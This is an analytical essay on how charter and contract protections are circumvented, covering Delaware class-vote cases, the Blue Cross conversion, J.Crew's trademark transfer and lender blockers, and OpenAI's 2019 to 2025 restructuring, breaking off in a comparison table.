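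The merger challenged in *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (2002) would cut the junior holders' stake in Juniper from about 29% to 7%, and their liquidation preference from about $115 million to $15 million. Juniper's charter gave them class votes on changes that materially harmed their rights and on the creation of any senior stock. Vice Chancellor Noble found that neither clause was likely to cover the merger, because the charter was newer than the Avatex decision and its drafters were "charged with knowledge" of it. He applied this reasoning even to the senior stock clause, which did not resemble section 242, and rejected Benchmark's reading of that clause although he called it "appealing and rational."

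Noble agreed that the clause did require the junior holders' vote for a later step, when Juniper would issue the new senior shares after the merger. But the charter let CIBC waive that vote unless the waiver would diminish the junior holders' liquidation preference or other financial rights. Because the deal was split into steps, the merger, which nobody could veto, would already have cut the preference by then. Noble therefore thought that CIBC could probably waive the vote, although he admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

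In Benchmark's case, a working veto might have let the junior holders insist on better terms, or it might have destroyed the company. Without new money, Juniper expected to breach its regulators' capital requirements within weeks and then face liquidation, in which the junior holders would have received little or nothing.

### Stream TV (2022): a clause that reached the assets

A company can also escape a rule by transferring its business to another company. Section 271 of the Delaware statute requires holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock to approve any decision to "sell, lease or exchange" all or substantially all of a company's assets. The charter of Stream TV Networks, a developer of glasses-free 3D screens, went further and required Class B shareholders to approve any "sale, lease or other disposition" of substantially all the company's assets or intellectual property.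 The founding Rajan family held most of the Class B stock.

By early 2020 Stream had defaulted on loans secured on everything it owned. Two outside directors, acting as a committee of the board, agreed to transfer all the assets to SeeCubic, a new company the lenders would set up. In return the lenders would cancel the debts. The Rajans, who had refused a similar plan, went to court to stop the transfer.

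The Court of Chancery ruled against them because it thought that the charter followed section 271, and that section 271 did not apply when a failing company handed its assets to secured lenders. The Supreme Court reversed in *Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc.* (2022). Justice Valihura reasoned that the charter's drafters could have copied the statute's "exchange" but wrote "other disposition", a wider term that plainly covers handing over property to settle a debt. She also held that section 271 has no exception for insolvent companies.

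The result is consistent with Warner, because in both cases the court gave weight to whether the drafters had copied the statute or departed from it. But the veto protected a family that had run the company into default, against lenders with a strong claim to the assets. Nobody in the case argued that shareholders must approve a foreclosure ordered by a court, so creditors may still be able to take the business even if a clause on disposals stops directors from giving it away.

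In 2023, Delaware's legislature responded without overruling the decision. It let insolvent companies sell pledged assets without a shareholder vote in certain circumstances, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2023). One is a sale agreed between the board and the lender, provided that the assets are worth no more than the debt the sale eliminates. A company can opt out by expressly requiring shareholder approval in its charter, according to JD Supra's *DCGL Amendment May Breathe New Life Into Zombie Companies*. A general clause requiring a vote on asset sales may no longer be enough. Greenberg Traurig's *Drafting of Corporate and M&A Documents* (2023) notes that, under the new law, such clauses do not cover these sales of pledged property if the clauses take effect from August 2023.

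### The Trade Desk (2024): moving to Nevada

The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, went public in 2016 with a charter that entrenched five of its articles. Article X, one of the five, required holders of two-thirds of the voting power to approve any decision "to amend or repeal, or adopt any provision" inconsistent with them. In September 2024 the board proposed to turn the company into a Nevada corporation. Both sides in the lawsuit accepted that the Nevada charter would be inconsistent with some of the entrenched articles.

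The company planned to use section 266 of the Delaware statute, which lets a corporation convert directly into an entity of another state if holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve. Jeff Green, the chief executive and co-founder, controlled about 49% of the votes. He needed about 2% of the votes held by others to reach a majority, and would have needed about 35% of them to reach two-thirds.

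Stephen Gunderson, a shareholder, sued to enforce the higher threshold. He relied on Avatex, where the Supreme Court had called the disappearance of a charter a repeal. A conversion also ends the company's existence under Delaware law and leaves its charter without effect, so he argued that it repealed the protected articles. Fioravanti answered that the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" had decided Avatex, not the word "repeal", which Warner's clause also contained. Article X had nothing like the decisive words, so it applied only to amendments under section 242.

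He found support in another article of the charter, which gave each class of common stock a vote on certain mergers and on other transactions with similar effects. This showed that the drafters knew how to cover more than amendments. Gunderson's lawyer also conceded at the hearing that the company could have moved by merging with a Nevada company without Article X applying. This concession made it hard to explain why a conversion with the same result should need more votes.

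Gunderson had a stronger argument from the history of section 266. Until 2022, a conversion required the consent of every shareholder, including those without votes. That made conversion useless to listed companies, so the drafters of Article X had no reason to guard against it in 2016. When the legislature lowered the requirement to a majority, it addressed this problem by providing that, for companies incorporated before August 2022, any charter provision restricting mergers also restricts conversions. But Article X did not restrict mergers, so the rule did not help Gunderson. The 2022 change gave The Trade Desk a more convenient way to do what it could already have done by merger.

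The two-thirds requirement had never protected the five articles from a majority willing to merge, though Green had not needed that easier route before. The clubhouse rule had the same weakness, since 51 votes could defeat it.

### After the ruling

Fioravanti decided the case on 6 November 2024, eight days before the shareholders' meeting, and made an immediate appeal possible. According to the law firm Morris James (2025), nobody appealed and the company moved to Nevada. The Delaware Supreme Court therefore had no chance in this case to say whether it agrees with Fioravanti about conversions, although the decision follows closely from the court's ruling in Avatex.

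The ruling also addressed only whether the company had the legal power to convert on a majority vote. Delaware courts separately ask whether directors used a legal power fairly, and Gunderson had reserved that claim for later. Three months afterwards, the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in a case about the travel company Tripadvisor's move to Nevada. It applied the business judgment rule, under which courts largely defer to directors, instead of the much stricter entire fairness test. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court* (2025) explains that the court did so because the shareholders had not alleged any existing or threatened lawsuit that the directors might be trying to escape.

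A move can also change which judges hear a dispute. When Tesla moved from Delaware to Texas, it adopted a bylaw sending certain shareholder lawsuits to Texas. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery enforced the bylaw against three suits that shareholders had filed in Delaware before the move took effect. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects Race to the Courthouse* (2026) reports that the court rejected the shareholders' argument, which relied on a provision of section 266 that preserves a company's earlier obligations. The court thought the case for enforcement was especially strong because Tesla had announced the bylaw before the shareholders sued. Shareholders who expect a Delaware judge to enforce their charter may therefore be sent to another state's courts by a majority.

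Other companies have left with broad support. Foley & Lardner report that Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, converted into a Texas corporation in December 2025 with the approval of about 78% of its voting power, enough to meet even a two-thirds requirement. The legislature has not made leaving harder since. Its 2026 amendments, described in Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), did not change section 266.

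### Form and substance

Gunderson argued more broadly that courts should look at what a transaction does instead of which section of the statute it uses. The Avatex merger is a good example of why. Xetava had no business, and its only purpose was to remove the preferred shareholders' rights. The preferred shareholders pointed this out, but Veasey declined to consider the merger's economic purpose, and they won only because of the wording of their clause. With Warner's wording, the same merger would have needed no class vote.

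Article X also applied notwithstanding "any provision of law that might otherwise permit a lesser vote or no vote", which an ordinary reader could easily take to cover a conversion. Fioravanti read the phrase as part of a proviso that could only qualify the text before it, which was about amendments. Delaware courts also require a charter to state a high voting requirement clearly and unambiguously.

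He answered the complaint by arguing that attention to form respects what drafters choose. For decades the courts had told drafters which words extend a vote to mergers, and other companies had used those words. Reading them into a charter that left them out would give shareholders a right they had not bargained for and unsettle other charters that relied on the distinction. He accepted that substance can matter when a court has to work out what drafters meant, but saw no need to consider it here. Allen had made a related point in Warner, where he said a broad reading would have given one group of holders a veto over every merger that hurt them.

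This reply is persuasive for investors such as Benchmark, whose representative knew that preferred shareholders sometimes negotiate votes on mergers. It is less convincing for people who buy a company's listed shares, or take a job there, relying on what its charter appears to promise. They usually have not read Avatex and had no part in drafting the charter. Predictability mainly benefits those who know the rule, including managers looking for a way around it.

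Delaware's judges refuse to consider whether a merger is in substance a charter amendment, which is nearly the opposite of the approach Colombia's Constitutional Court took when it asked whether an amendment actually replaced the constitution. Delaware's approach gives shareholders less protection when a charter's drafters make a mistake, but later drafters can see exactly how to avoid it. After 35 years of consistent decisions, anyone writing a Delaware charter would be unwise to count on a judge to repair such a mistake.

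### What a drafter has to write

A charter should therefore name each corporate act that could remove the protected provision. A clause requiring a vote on amendments should cover any amendment, alteration or repeal "whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise". The charter of any company incorporated since August 2022 needs to mention conversion separately, because the statute no longer automatically extends a merger clause to conversions. The 1992 decision shows that a court may read little into the words "or otherwise" when they stand alone. A transfer of assets needs a separate clause, preferably with a term as broad as Stream's "other disposition" and an express reference to pledged assets if the vote is meant to cover them.

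Even the Avatex wording does not guarantee a vote. In a 2012 case, the charter contained that wording, but the Court of Chancery found that nothing had been altered because the disputed step only carried out a right the charter already granted. The Avatex clause also applied only where a merger harmed the holders' own rights. A rule that protects a public mission would need a different trigger, because a merger could abandon the mission without reducing the value of its guardians' shares.

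The charter should also state the vote threshold, since the legislature can lower the default. Until 2023, listed companies needed a majority of all outstanding shares to change the number of shares they may issue. The legislature then lowered this to a majority of the votes cast. Many older charters repeated the previous standard, but the Court of Chancery held in 2024 that repeating it did not preserve it, and the 2026 amendments confirm this for clauses of any date. Richards, Layton & Finger explain that a company keeps the stricter rule only if its charter expressly opts out of the new one or requires a greater or additional vote, such as two-thirds. A clause that only repeats current law may give no protection when the law changes.

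## Blue Cross of California and J.Crew: moving the assets to a subsidiary

A company can also escape a rule by moving assets into a subsidiary, without merging or changing its legal home. In 1993, the nonprofit health insurer Blue Cross of California moved assets it held for charitable purposes, and in 2016 the clothing retailer J.Crew moved trademarks it had pledged to its lenders. California officials later made Blue Cross give the value of its business to charity. J.Crew's lenders got no comparable remedy, and other lenders responded by writing stricter contracts.

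### Blue Cross of California, 1993–1996

In 1993 Blue Cross moved most of its insurance programmes into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. It owned 80% of WellPoint, and outside investors owned the rest. State regulators approved the move without requiring any formal distribution to charity, according to Consumer Reports (2013). Their decision had some logic, because Blue Cross had exchanged a business for most of the shares in it and was perhaps no poorer. But nobody had committed those shares to a charitable use, and WellPoint's managers now had outside investors to satisfy.

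In 1994 the California Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, decided that the transaction had failed to protect the charitable assets. Blue Cross offered to give $100 million to a foundation, but the commissioner rejected the offer. In September, under pressure from the state and consumer groups, Blue Cross announced plans for a foundation with more than $2 billion, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. The foundation would pay for care for children of uninsured families, mobile screening clinics and poison control centres. The department also hired independent consultants to value the company and advise on how to set up the foundations, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004).

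By February 1996 regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole 80% stake in WellPoint to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). WellPoint's shareholders approved a merger with Blue Cross that May. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996) reports that shareholders would receive a $10 dividend and 0.667 of a share in the combined company for each WellPoint share. On Blue Cross's 80 million shares, that came to $800 million in cash and about 53 million new shares. The combined company took over the Blue Cross name and about 310,000 Blue Cross members.

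Two new foundations received the money. According to the Los Angeles Business Journal, the California Endowment started with $900 million and the California HealthCare Foundation with $2.1 billion. Consumer Reports gives a higher total of over $3.2 billion, possibly because the value of the WellPoint shares kept changing. By either figure, the public received at least 30 times what Blue Cross had first offered. The California Endowment still has more than $3 billion in assets.

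### Why the obligation followed the assets

The officials relied on the principle that charitable assets stay bound to charitable purposes when they change hands. A charity has no owners who can take its wealth for themselves. Its directors may sell a building or a whole business, but the proceeds remain subject to the same purposes as what they sold. California's rule on property that a dissolved club held in trust works similarly.

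The principle protects the public only if the charity receives full value. If the commissioner had accepted $100 million, the foundations would have received about 3% of what they eventually got, and Blue Cross could still have claimed that it had met its obligation. The valuation mattered as much as the principle, as it did again when OpenAI restructured.

The principle also protected the money but not the activity. Californians who wanted a nonprofit insurer lost one, and the foundations that replaced it make grants instead of providing insurance. That may have been a good exchange. The USC Center on Philanthropy and Public Policy's *Health Philanthropy* counts more than 20 foundations in California that came from health conversions, with over $7 billion between them, more than half the national total. But the outcome would give little comfort to a founder who cares about how an organisation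 does its work as well as where its wealth goes.

According to Managed Care's *Health Plan Foundations*, many states now require some or all of the assets from a conversion to stay in charitable use, usually for a purpose close to the original organisation's mission. California also passed a law in 1996 that requires nonprofits running hospitals and similar facilities to notify the Attorney General and get written consent before transferring a material amount of their assets to a for-profit company (Corporations Code, section 5914). The Attorney General must hold a public meeting and may consider whether the price is fair market value. Separate provisions cover health plans such as Blue Cross.

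Prior approval alone would not have been enough, since regulators had approved the WellPoint transaction in 1993. The valuation and the public meeting are probably the more useful additions, because they make it harder for officials to approve a transfer without asking what the charity is giving up. The law was limited to health facilities and to transfers to for-profit companies, and the legislature later had to add section 5920 to cover transfers to other nonprofits.

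### J.Crew's loan and its subsidiaries

J.Crew's lenders had only a contract to rely on. In 2011 two private equity firms, TPG and Leonard Green, bought the company for $3.1 billion and had it take on $1.6 billion of new debt. Most of this was a term loan secured on J.Crew's assets, including its trademarks. In 2013 the J.Crew group borrowed another $500 million, largely to pay its owners a dividend, by issuing unsecured notes whose interest it could add to the debt instead of paying in cash. By 2016 sales were weak, and the notes were due in 2019. *J. Crew, Nine West, and the Complexities of Financial Distress* (Ayotte and Scully, 2021) describes how the company refinanced them at the term lenders' expense.

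A loan contract contains covenants, which are promises by the borrower to do or not do certain things. J.Crew had promised not to make "investments", including transfers to its own subsidiaries, except within listed allowances that lawyers call baskets. The contract also divided J.Crew's subsidiaries into restricted ones, which had to obey the covenants, and unrestricted ones, which did not. If a borrower validly moves an asset to an unrestricted subsidiary, the lenders lose their claim on that asset, and the subsidiary can borrow against it without limit.

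Borrowers have legitimate reasons to want unrestricted subsidiaries. The gambling company Scientific Games gave its social gaming business this status in 2016 so that the business could seek partners and investors separately, and sold a minority stake in it to the public in 2019. This example comes from *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions* (Buccola and Nini, 2024), the main study of how lenders reacted to J.Crew.

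Buccola and Nini also note that loan contracts have long required every lender's consent to release collateral outright. That requirement is as strict as the unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation. But a transfer within the baskets released the trademarks from the collateral without any lender voting on it, even though any lender could have vetoed an amendment that did the same thing.

### How the trademarks left

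The loan agreement ran to more than 87,000 words, and its section on investments had 21 exceptions. J.Crew used three of them:

1. An outside firm valued the trademarks at $347 million.
2. One basket allowed J.Crew to invest $150 million in restricted subsidiaries that were not themselves parties to the loan. Another allowed $100 million of investments of any kind. Together they allowed $250 million, or about 72% of the trademarks' value.
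3. In December 2016 J.Crew transferred a 72.04% interest in the trademarks to J.Crew Cayman, a restricted subsidiary that was not a party to the loan.
4. A third exception, section 7.02(t), let such a subsidiary make further investments if it financed them with "proceeds" from an investment it had received. J.Crew treated the trademarks themselves as proceeds, and the Cayman subsidiary passed them to a new unrestricted subsidiary.
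5. The unrestricted subsidiary licensed the trademarks back to J.Crew, which kept using them in return for a fee.

Torys' *The J.Crew “trap door” and its implications for the future of leveraged finance* (2019) adds that both dollar limits could rise with the company's total assets and earnings. Before any such increase, J.Crew could have moved only $100 million directly to an unrestricted subsidiary, but section 7.02(t), which lenders came to call the trap door, raised this to $250 million.

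Ayotte and Scully think J.Crew had probably negotiated section 7.02(t) so it could invest abroad without triggering American taxes. They point out that adding the word "cash" before "proceeds" would have stopped the transfer. The valuation also mattered, as it had for Blue Cross. If the outside firm had valued the trademarks at $250 million, the baskets would have covered all of them.

### The vote that ended the dispute

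The lenders' agent, Bank of America, released their claim on the transferred trademarks. A group of lenders replaced the agent, but the transfer was now harder to undo because their representative had agreed to it. J.Crew then asked a New York court to declare the transfer valid.

J.Crew Group's *Form 8-K* (2017) sets out two linked offers the company made in June 2017. Holders of the unsecured notes, which had grown to $566.5 million, could exchange them for up to $250 million of new notes secured on the trademarks, plus shares in the parent company. J.Crew also asked the term lenders to drop the litigation and let it move the remaining 27.96% of the trademarks. In return, it would buy back $150 million of their loans and tighten some covenants.

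The amendment needed only a majority. A lender who refused would get no repayment if the others accepted, and would lose the lawsuit as well. Lenders had three days to decide, and over 88% supported the amendment. That is weak evidence that they liked it, because they were choosing between joining and being left behind, like most states considering the American constitution in 1788. Some also had money on both sides, since the creditors who had agreed in advance to support the deal held about 67% of the unsecured notes and 28% of the term loan.

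After the restructuring, the term lenders could expect to recover 41 cents on the dollar, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the law firm Locke Lord (2017). Some of them sued, and in *Eaton Vance Mgt. v. Wilmington Sav. Fund Socy., FSB* (2019), New York's Appellate Division held that a clause restricting lawsuits by individual lenders did not cover claims that J.Crew had moved substantially all the collateral without unanimous approval. But Buccola and Nini report that disputes over such transfers have always settled, so no court has decided whether the basic technique is lawful. J.Crew filed for bankruptcy in May 2020.

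### The J.Crew blocker

Lenders began adding clauses known as J.Crew blockers to new loans. Orrick's *A “Trap Door” Intact* (2020) describes two common kinds. One forbids the borrower to transfer material intellectual property out of the lenders' reach. The other stops restricted subsidiaries that are not parties to the loan from investing in unrestricted ones, which closes the trap door. The amendment to J.Crew's own loan deleted section 7.02(t) and protected Madewell, the company's other main brand, from a similar transfer.

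To measure how widely such clauses spread, Buccola and Nini read 664 contracts for large secured loans to risky companies, signed between January 2016 and June 2022. They recorded whether each contract allowed unrestricted subsidiaries, how large its baskets were, and whether it protected intellectual property. For comparison, they looked at another manoeuvre, the uptier, which the mattress maker Serta Simmons made famous in June 2020. In an uptier, a borrower persuades a bare majority of lenders to let new debt rank ahead of the existing loan, then lets only those lenders exchange their old loans for the new debt.

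| Protection in new loans | Before the method became known | By mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No unrestricted subsidiaries at all | About half | About half |
| Intellectual property blocker, where unrestricted subsidiaries are allowed | None | More than half |
| Any block on uptiers | About 40% | About 85% |
| All affected lenders must agree before new debt ranks ahead | About 10% | About 70% |

Protection against uptiers spread within a year or two, but intellectual property blockers took much longer. Their frequency rose by only about 6 percentage points between J.Crew's transfer and mid-2020, then by about another 45 points over the next two years, and the baskets did not shrink.

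Buccola and Nini conclude that lenders chose to keep unrestricted subsidiaries. The market reacted quickly to uptiers and could have banned these subsidiaries too, so borrowers' freedom to use them is probably worth more than the risk it creates for lenders. Ayotte and Scully argue instead that the slow and uneven response shows that no drafter, however expert, can foresee every way others might combine a contract's clauses.

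The unchanged use of unrestricted subsidiaries fits Buccola and Nini's view, but lenders' delay in protecting intellectual property is harder to explain as a choice. They call the delay "mysterious" and suggest that lenders changed their minds after five companies moved intellectual property in this way between April and July 2020. That is plausible, but Torys was telling lenders in 2019 to consider protecting core assets and to limit "proceeds" to cash. Most lenders took at least another year to adopt the remedy, which suggests that many needed to see repeated losses first.

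### Do lenders charge for weak clauses?

If lenders charged more for loans with gaps, borrowers would have a reason to close them. Buccola and Nini did not test whether J.Crew blockers affected interest rates. The closest evidence is a study of uptiers, *Price Discipline for Non-Price Loan Terms* (Badawi, Buccola and Nini, 2023). It covered 282 loans that were already trading at low prices when three companies announced uptiers in the summer of 2020, and compared price changes for loans that allowed an uptier with price changes for loans that blocked one.

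The average difference was nearly one percentage point, but it was barely statistically significant and did not hold up when the researchers chose other reasonable dates around the announcements. They could not tell whether investors had ignored the clauses or the data were too noisy to show an effect. They suggest lawyers and trade associations may have done more than prices to spread the new protections. People who rely on a charter therefore have reason to be cautious about assuming that market prices would have revealed a gap in it.

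### Envision Healthcare and the next gap

By 2025, 89% of European loans for buyouts and full refinancings and 44% of European high-yield bonds had some form of J.Crew blocker, Spence reports for the research firm Octus in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers*. Spence finds that most of these blockers are weak. Only about 10% of those in loans and 4% of those in bonds protected material assets other than intellectual property and had no major defect.

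One defect is that many blockers forbid only transfers to an unrestricted subsidiary. A company's board can instead reclassify an existing restricted subsidiary, along with everything it owns, as unrestricted by resolution. The assets stay where they are, so a ban on transfers does not apply. Envision Healthcare, a medical staffing company, avoided a blocker this way. The Trade Desk exploited a similar gap when it moved to Nevada. In 2025, 16% of the blockers in European loans and 39% of those in bonds still did not cover reclassification.

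Drafters who close that gap may leave another, because a borrower might move assets to a *restricted* subsidiary that has not guaranteed the loan and have it borrow against them. In a 2022 draft of their study, Buccola and Nini wrote that this was not usually feasible for a company in distress, because restricted subsidiaries still have to obey limits on new debt. Within about two years, lenders were guarding against the move. Octus quotes a clause from a July 2024 loan to the cinema chain AMC as an example of a "Pluralsight" blocker, named after a technology training company, which bars any subsidiary that has not guaranteed the loan from owning the protected assets. Spence found only four European loans with this protection in 2025.

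Companies still restructure their debts in these and related ways. Miller (2026), in *Q1 LMT Covenant, Spread Changes Pre- and Post-Transaction, By the Numbers*, counts 11 such deals involving widely held American loans in the first quarter of 2026, roughly the pace of the previous two years. This suggests that closing one route has not reduced the overall number of deals. It does not show that J.Crew blockers fail, because the count includes methods they were never meant to stop.

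### Repair afterwards or protection in advance

California officials could act after the transfer because Blue Cross's obligation did not depend on the exact words of a contract. They asked whether the public still had the value of the charity's assets, regardless of how those assets had been moved. Luckily for them, Blue Cross still held 80% of WellPoint, which gave them an identifiable asset to claim. If it had sold the shares cheaply and spent the money, a ruling in 1994 might have come too late.

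This kind of protection depends on officials being willing to use it. The state accepted the transaction in 1993, then reversed itself while consumer groups were pressing for more. Reopening an approved deal also has a drawback, since investors had bought shares in WellPoint before its main shareholder had to give up its whole stake. Lenders who write their protection in advance don't need a regulator, and both sides know the terms before any money changes hands. But they are protected only against methods their lawyers thought of, and a majority of lenders may be able to give that protection away, as a majority of J.Crew's lenders did.

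The later rules mostly targeted the method that had just been used. California wrote its 1996 law for health facilities moving assets to for-profit companies, and many J.Crew blockers cover only transfers of intellectual property. A broader clause would limit how much value can leave by any method. CreditSights' *The Bottom Line* describes one version, a fixed cap on all investment in unrestricted subsidiaries. Such caps are more common in privately negotiated loans than in widely sold ones. A cap still depends on an honest valuation. Buccola and Nini warn that a borrower could move intellectual property worth $500 million through baskets that allow only $100 million by understating its value. Loan contracts typically accept the borrower's good-faith estimate and only sometimes require an independent opinion.

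## OpenAI, 2019 to 2026: the restructuring and the legal fight over it

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and in 2019 moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary, much as Blue Cross of California had done in 1993. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended this control without requiring an amendment to the nonprofit's mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California got OpenAI to change the plan. Elon Musk, one of the founders, took OpenAI to trial but lost because he had sued too late.

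### The nonprofit and its purpose

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were among the founders of OpenAI in December 2015. It was a Delaware nonprofit corporation with its headquarters in California, so officials in both states later had a say in its restructuring. Under the original certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2025) quotes in a court filing against Musk, the corporation's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning it would publish its work for anyone to use.

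In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate. The new purpose, which matches what OpenAI calls its mission, was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The amendment also replaced the promise about open source with a promise to seek to distribute the technology. OpenAI thus used the amendment route once, to remove a promise that the words "when applicable" had already weakened.

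The founders had announced that donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI's tax filings show about $133 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020.

### The capped-profit subsidiary of 2019

By 2018 the board had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power that advanced AI needed. As an example of that need, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in a 2025 letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

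In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn a capped return from it, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. If the cap were ten times the investment, for example, someone who put in $1 million could receive at most $10 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

The nonprofit transferred assets to the subsidiary in return for a capped stake of its own, on top of its right to the profits above everyone's caps. According to the letter, an independent valuation put the stake at the fair market value of the assets. Employees received financial interests in the subsidiary too. The people and technology that mattered were now in a vehicle with outside investors, and three arrangements tied that vehicle to the mission:

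- The nonprofit wholly owned a company, OpenAI GP LLC, that had the power to manage the subsidiary.
- The subsidiary's operating agreement, a contract that covered every investor and employee, ranked the mission above any obligation to make a profit.
- OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.

The nonprofit's control did not depend on the size of its equity stake, which a 2023 news report put at about 2%. But the purpose clause in the nonprofit's certificate mentioned none of these arrangements, so OpenAI could later drop them without changing the clause.

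### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI's lawyers say that many potential investors declined to join the company's recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest made their money conditional on a change of structure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) says that OpenAI hoped for a fairly simple conversion a year after its board dismissed Altman and then took him back.

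On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would also own part of the PBC. Press reports in January 2025 valued this stake at about $30 billion, or 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation and 9% of the valuation it was seeking from new investors.

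The mission bound the nonprofit, and it constrained the business only because the nonprofit controlled it. Without that control, the nonprofit could have left its certificate unchanged and pursued the mission by making grants, while the company building AGI answered to its shareholders. Most of the assets had already left the nonprofit in 2019, so the plan only had to remove the nonprofit's control over them.

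The PBC could have adopted the same mission, but the mission would have had less legal force there. Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors must balance the public benefit against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects. Only shareholders with a significant stake can sue to enforce the public benefit. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, wrote that there had been no reported case of such enforcement in over a decade.

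### Who could object

The nonprofit's board had proposed the plan, and the investors stood to gain from it. The mission's intended beneficiaries had no vote and no clear right to sue. The main check was therefore the attorneys general, who supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes them in this case as "all of humanity". California's attorney general had authority because the charitable assets were in that state.

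Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 after reading news reports about OpenAI's restructuring plan, more than two months before the company announced it. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, and worked with California Attorney General Rob Bonta. Her office says it aimed to keep the safety mission ahead of the financial interests of the public benefit corporation (PBC), keep the nonprofit in control of the PBC, and get the nonprofit a fair deal in money and access to technology.

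On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. An open letter, Not For Private Gain, went to both attorneys general on 17 April. Musk, who had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February, asked California for permission to sue on the state's behalf, but the state refused in April.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings' office says the change came after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, while OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the board decided after talking to both offices and to civic leaders. Either way, the attorneys general had secured the most important concession without going to court.

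### The case against the revised plan

A week later, Not For Private Gain replied that "control" might mean little. OpenAI had said only that the nonprofit would control the PBC and be a large shareholder, so the group worked out what Delaware law would provide by default.

Its most important argument was that the nonprofit's power to appoint directors cannot restore the mission's priority if the PBC's charter requires directors to balance the mission against profit. A PBC director has that duty no matter who appointed them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for putting profit first, their replacements would face the same circumstances under the same legal duty and might have to make the same choice.

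The group also pointed out that shareholders' power is mostly limited to electing and removing directors, whereas the nonprofit had been managing the business itself. The attorneys general would also lose any power the nonprofit lost, because they supervise the nonprofit and have no direct authority over how a PBC's board weighs profit and purpose. The group asked them to require that the PBC's certificate rank the mission above all other interests, and that either the nonprofit or another independent enforcer have strong powers, protected against later amendment or dilution, to make the directors comply.

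### OpenAI's reply to the California petition

OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition from the nonprofits and labour leaders in a letter to Bonta dated 15 May 2025. They wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI meant to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That was correct in May, but the petitioners had accurately described the December plan, which still stood when they wrote in April.

The lawyers then argued that the restructuring would serve the mission. Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and that year Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI and Google $75 billion. The lawyers wrote that if OpenAI could not keep up, companies with no charitable mission would end up controlling AGI. They quoted the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the certificate. The Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective.

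This argument is serious, because an organisation that wants AGI to benefit everyone will have little influence if it can't afford to build advanced systems. But like Madison's appeal to necessity, it justifies only what the emergency requires. OpenAI completed its restructuring five months later with the nonprofit still in control, so investors did not need the nonprofit to give up control as the December plan had proposed. The mission is also for AGI to benefit everyone, whoever builds it. The same Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could therefore fall behind in some cases without failing in its mission.

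The lawyers also argued that even if all of the nonprofit's assets were subject to a charitable trust, those assets were mainly its stake in the subsidiary, which it had received for fair value in 2019. They said nobody had diverted the stake to private use, and the nonprofit would now exchange it for shares in the PBC, which would also serve charity.

California applied this principle to Blue Cross, and here too it protects the money but not the activity. The right to decide how a leading AI company behaves was arguably the nonprofit's most important asset, and grants for medical research cannot replace it. The lawyers dismissed Musk's $97.4 billion offer as irrelevant to the valuation because control would not change hands. That reasoning holds for the May plan, but the December plan would have transferred control, so a price for it would have mattered a great deal.

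The lawyers also rejected the comparison with the health conversions of the 1990s, writing that the nonprofit was not converting into anything and that California's law on such transfers applies only to health facilities. They were right about the statute, so OpenAI did not face the formal approval process that a hospital would have. But the general principle about charitable assets also applies outside health care. The lawyers instead compared OpenAI with Mozilla, where a nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit company that develops the Firefox browser. Mozilla is a fair example of a nonprofit pursuing its mission through a business, and the comparison depends on the nonprofit control that OpenAI had just agreed to keep.

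### What changed by October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general did not formally approve it. Each agreed not to object, in return for 20 commitments on matters such as safety decisions and advance notice of later changes. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the two earlier versions. On the four most important points, the comparison comes to this:

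| | Structure of 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business through a company it owns | Only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints the PBC's directors, can remove them, and can halt the release of a model on safety grounds |
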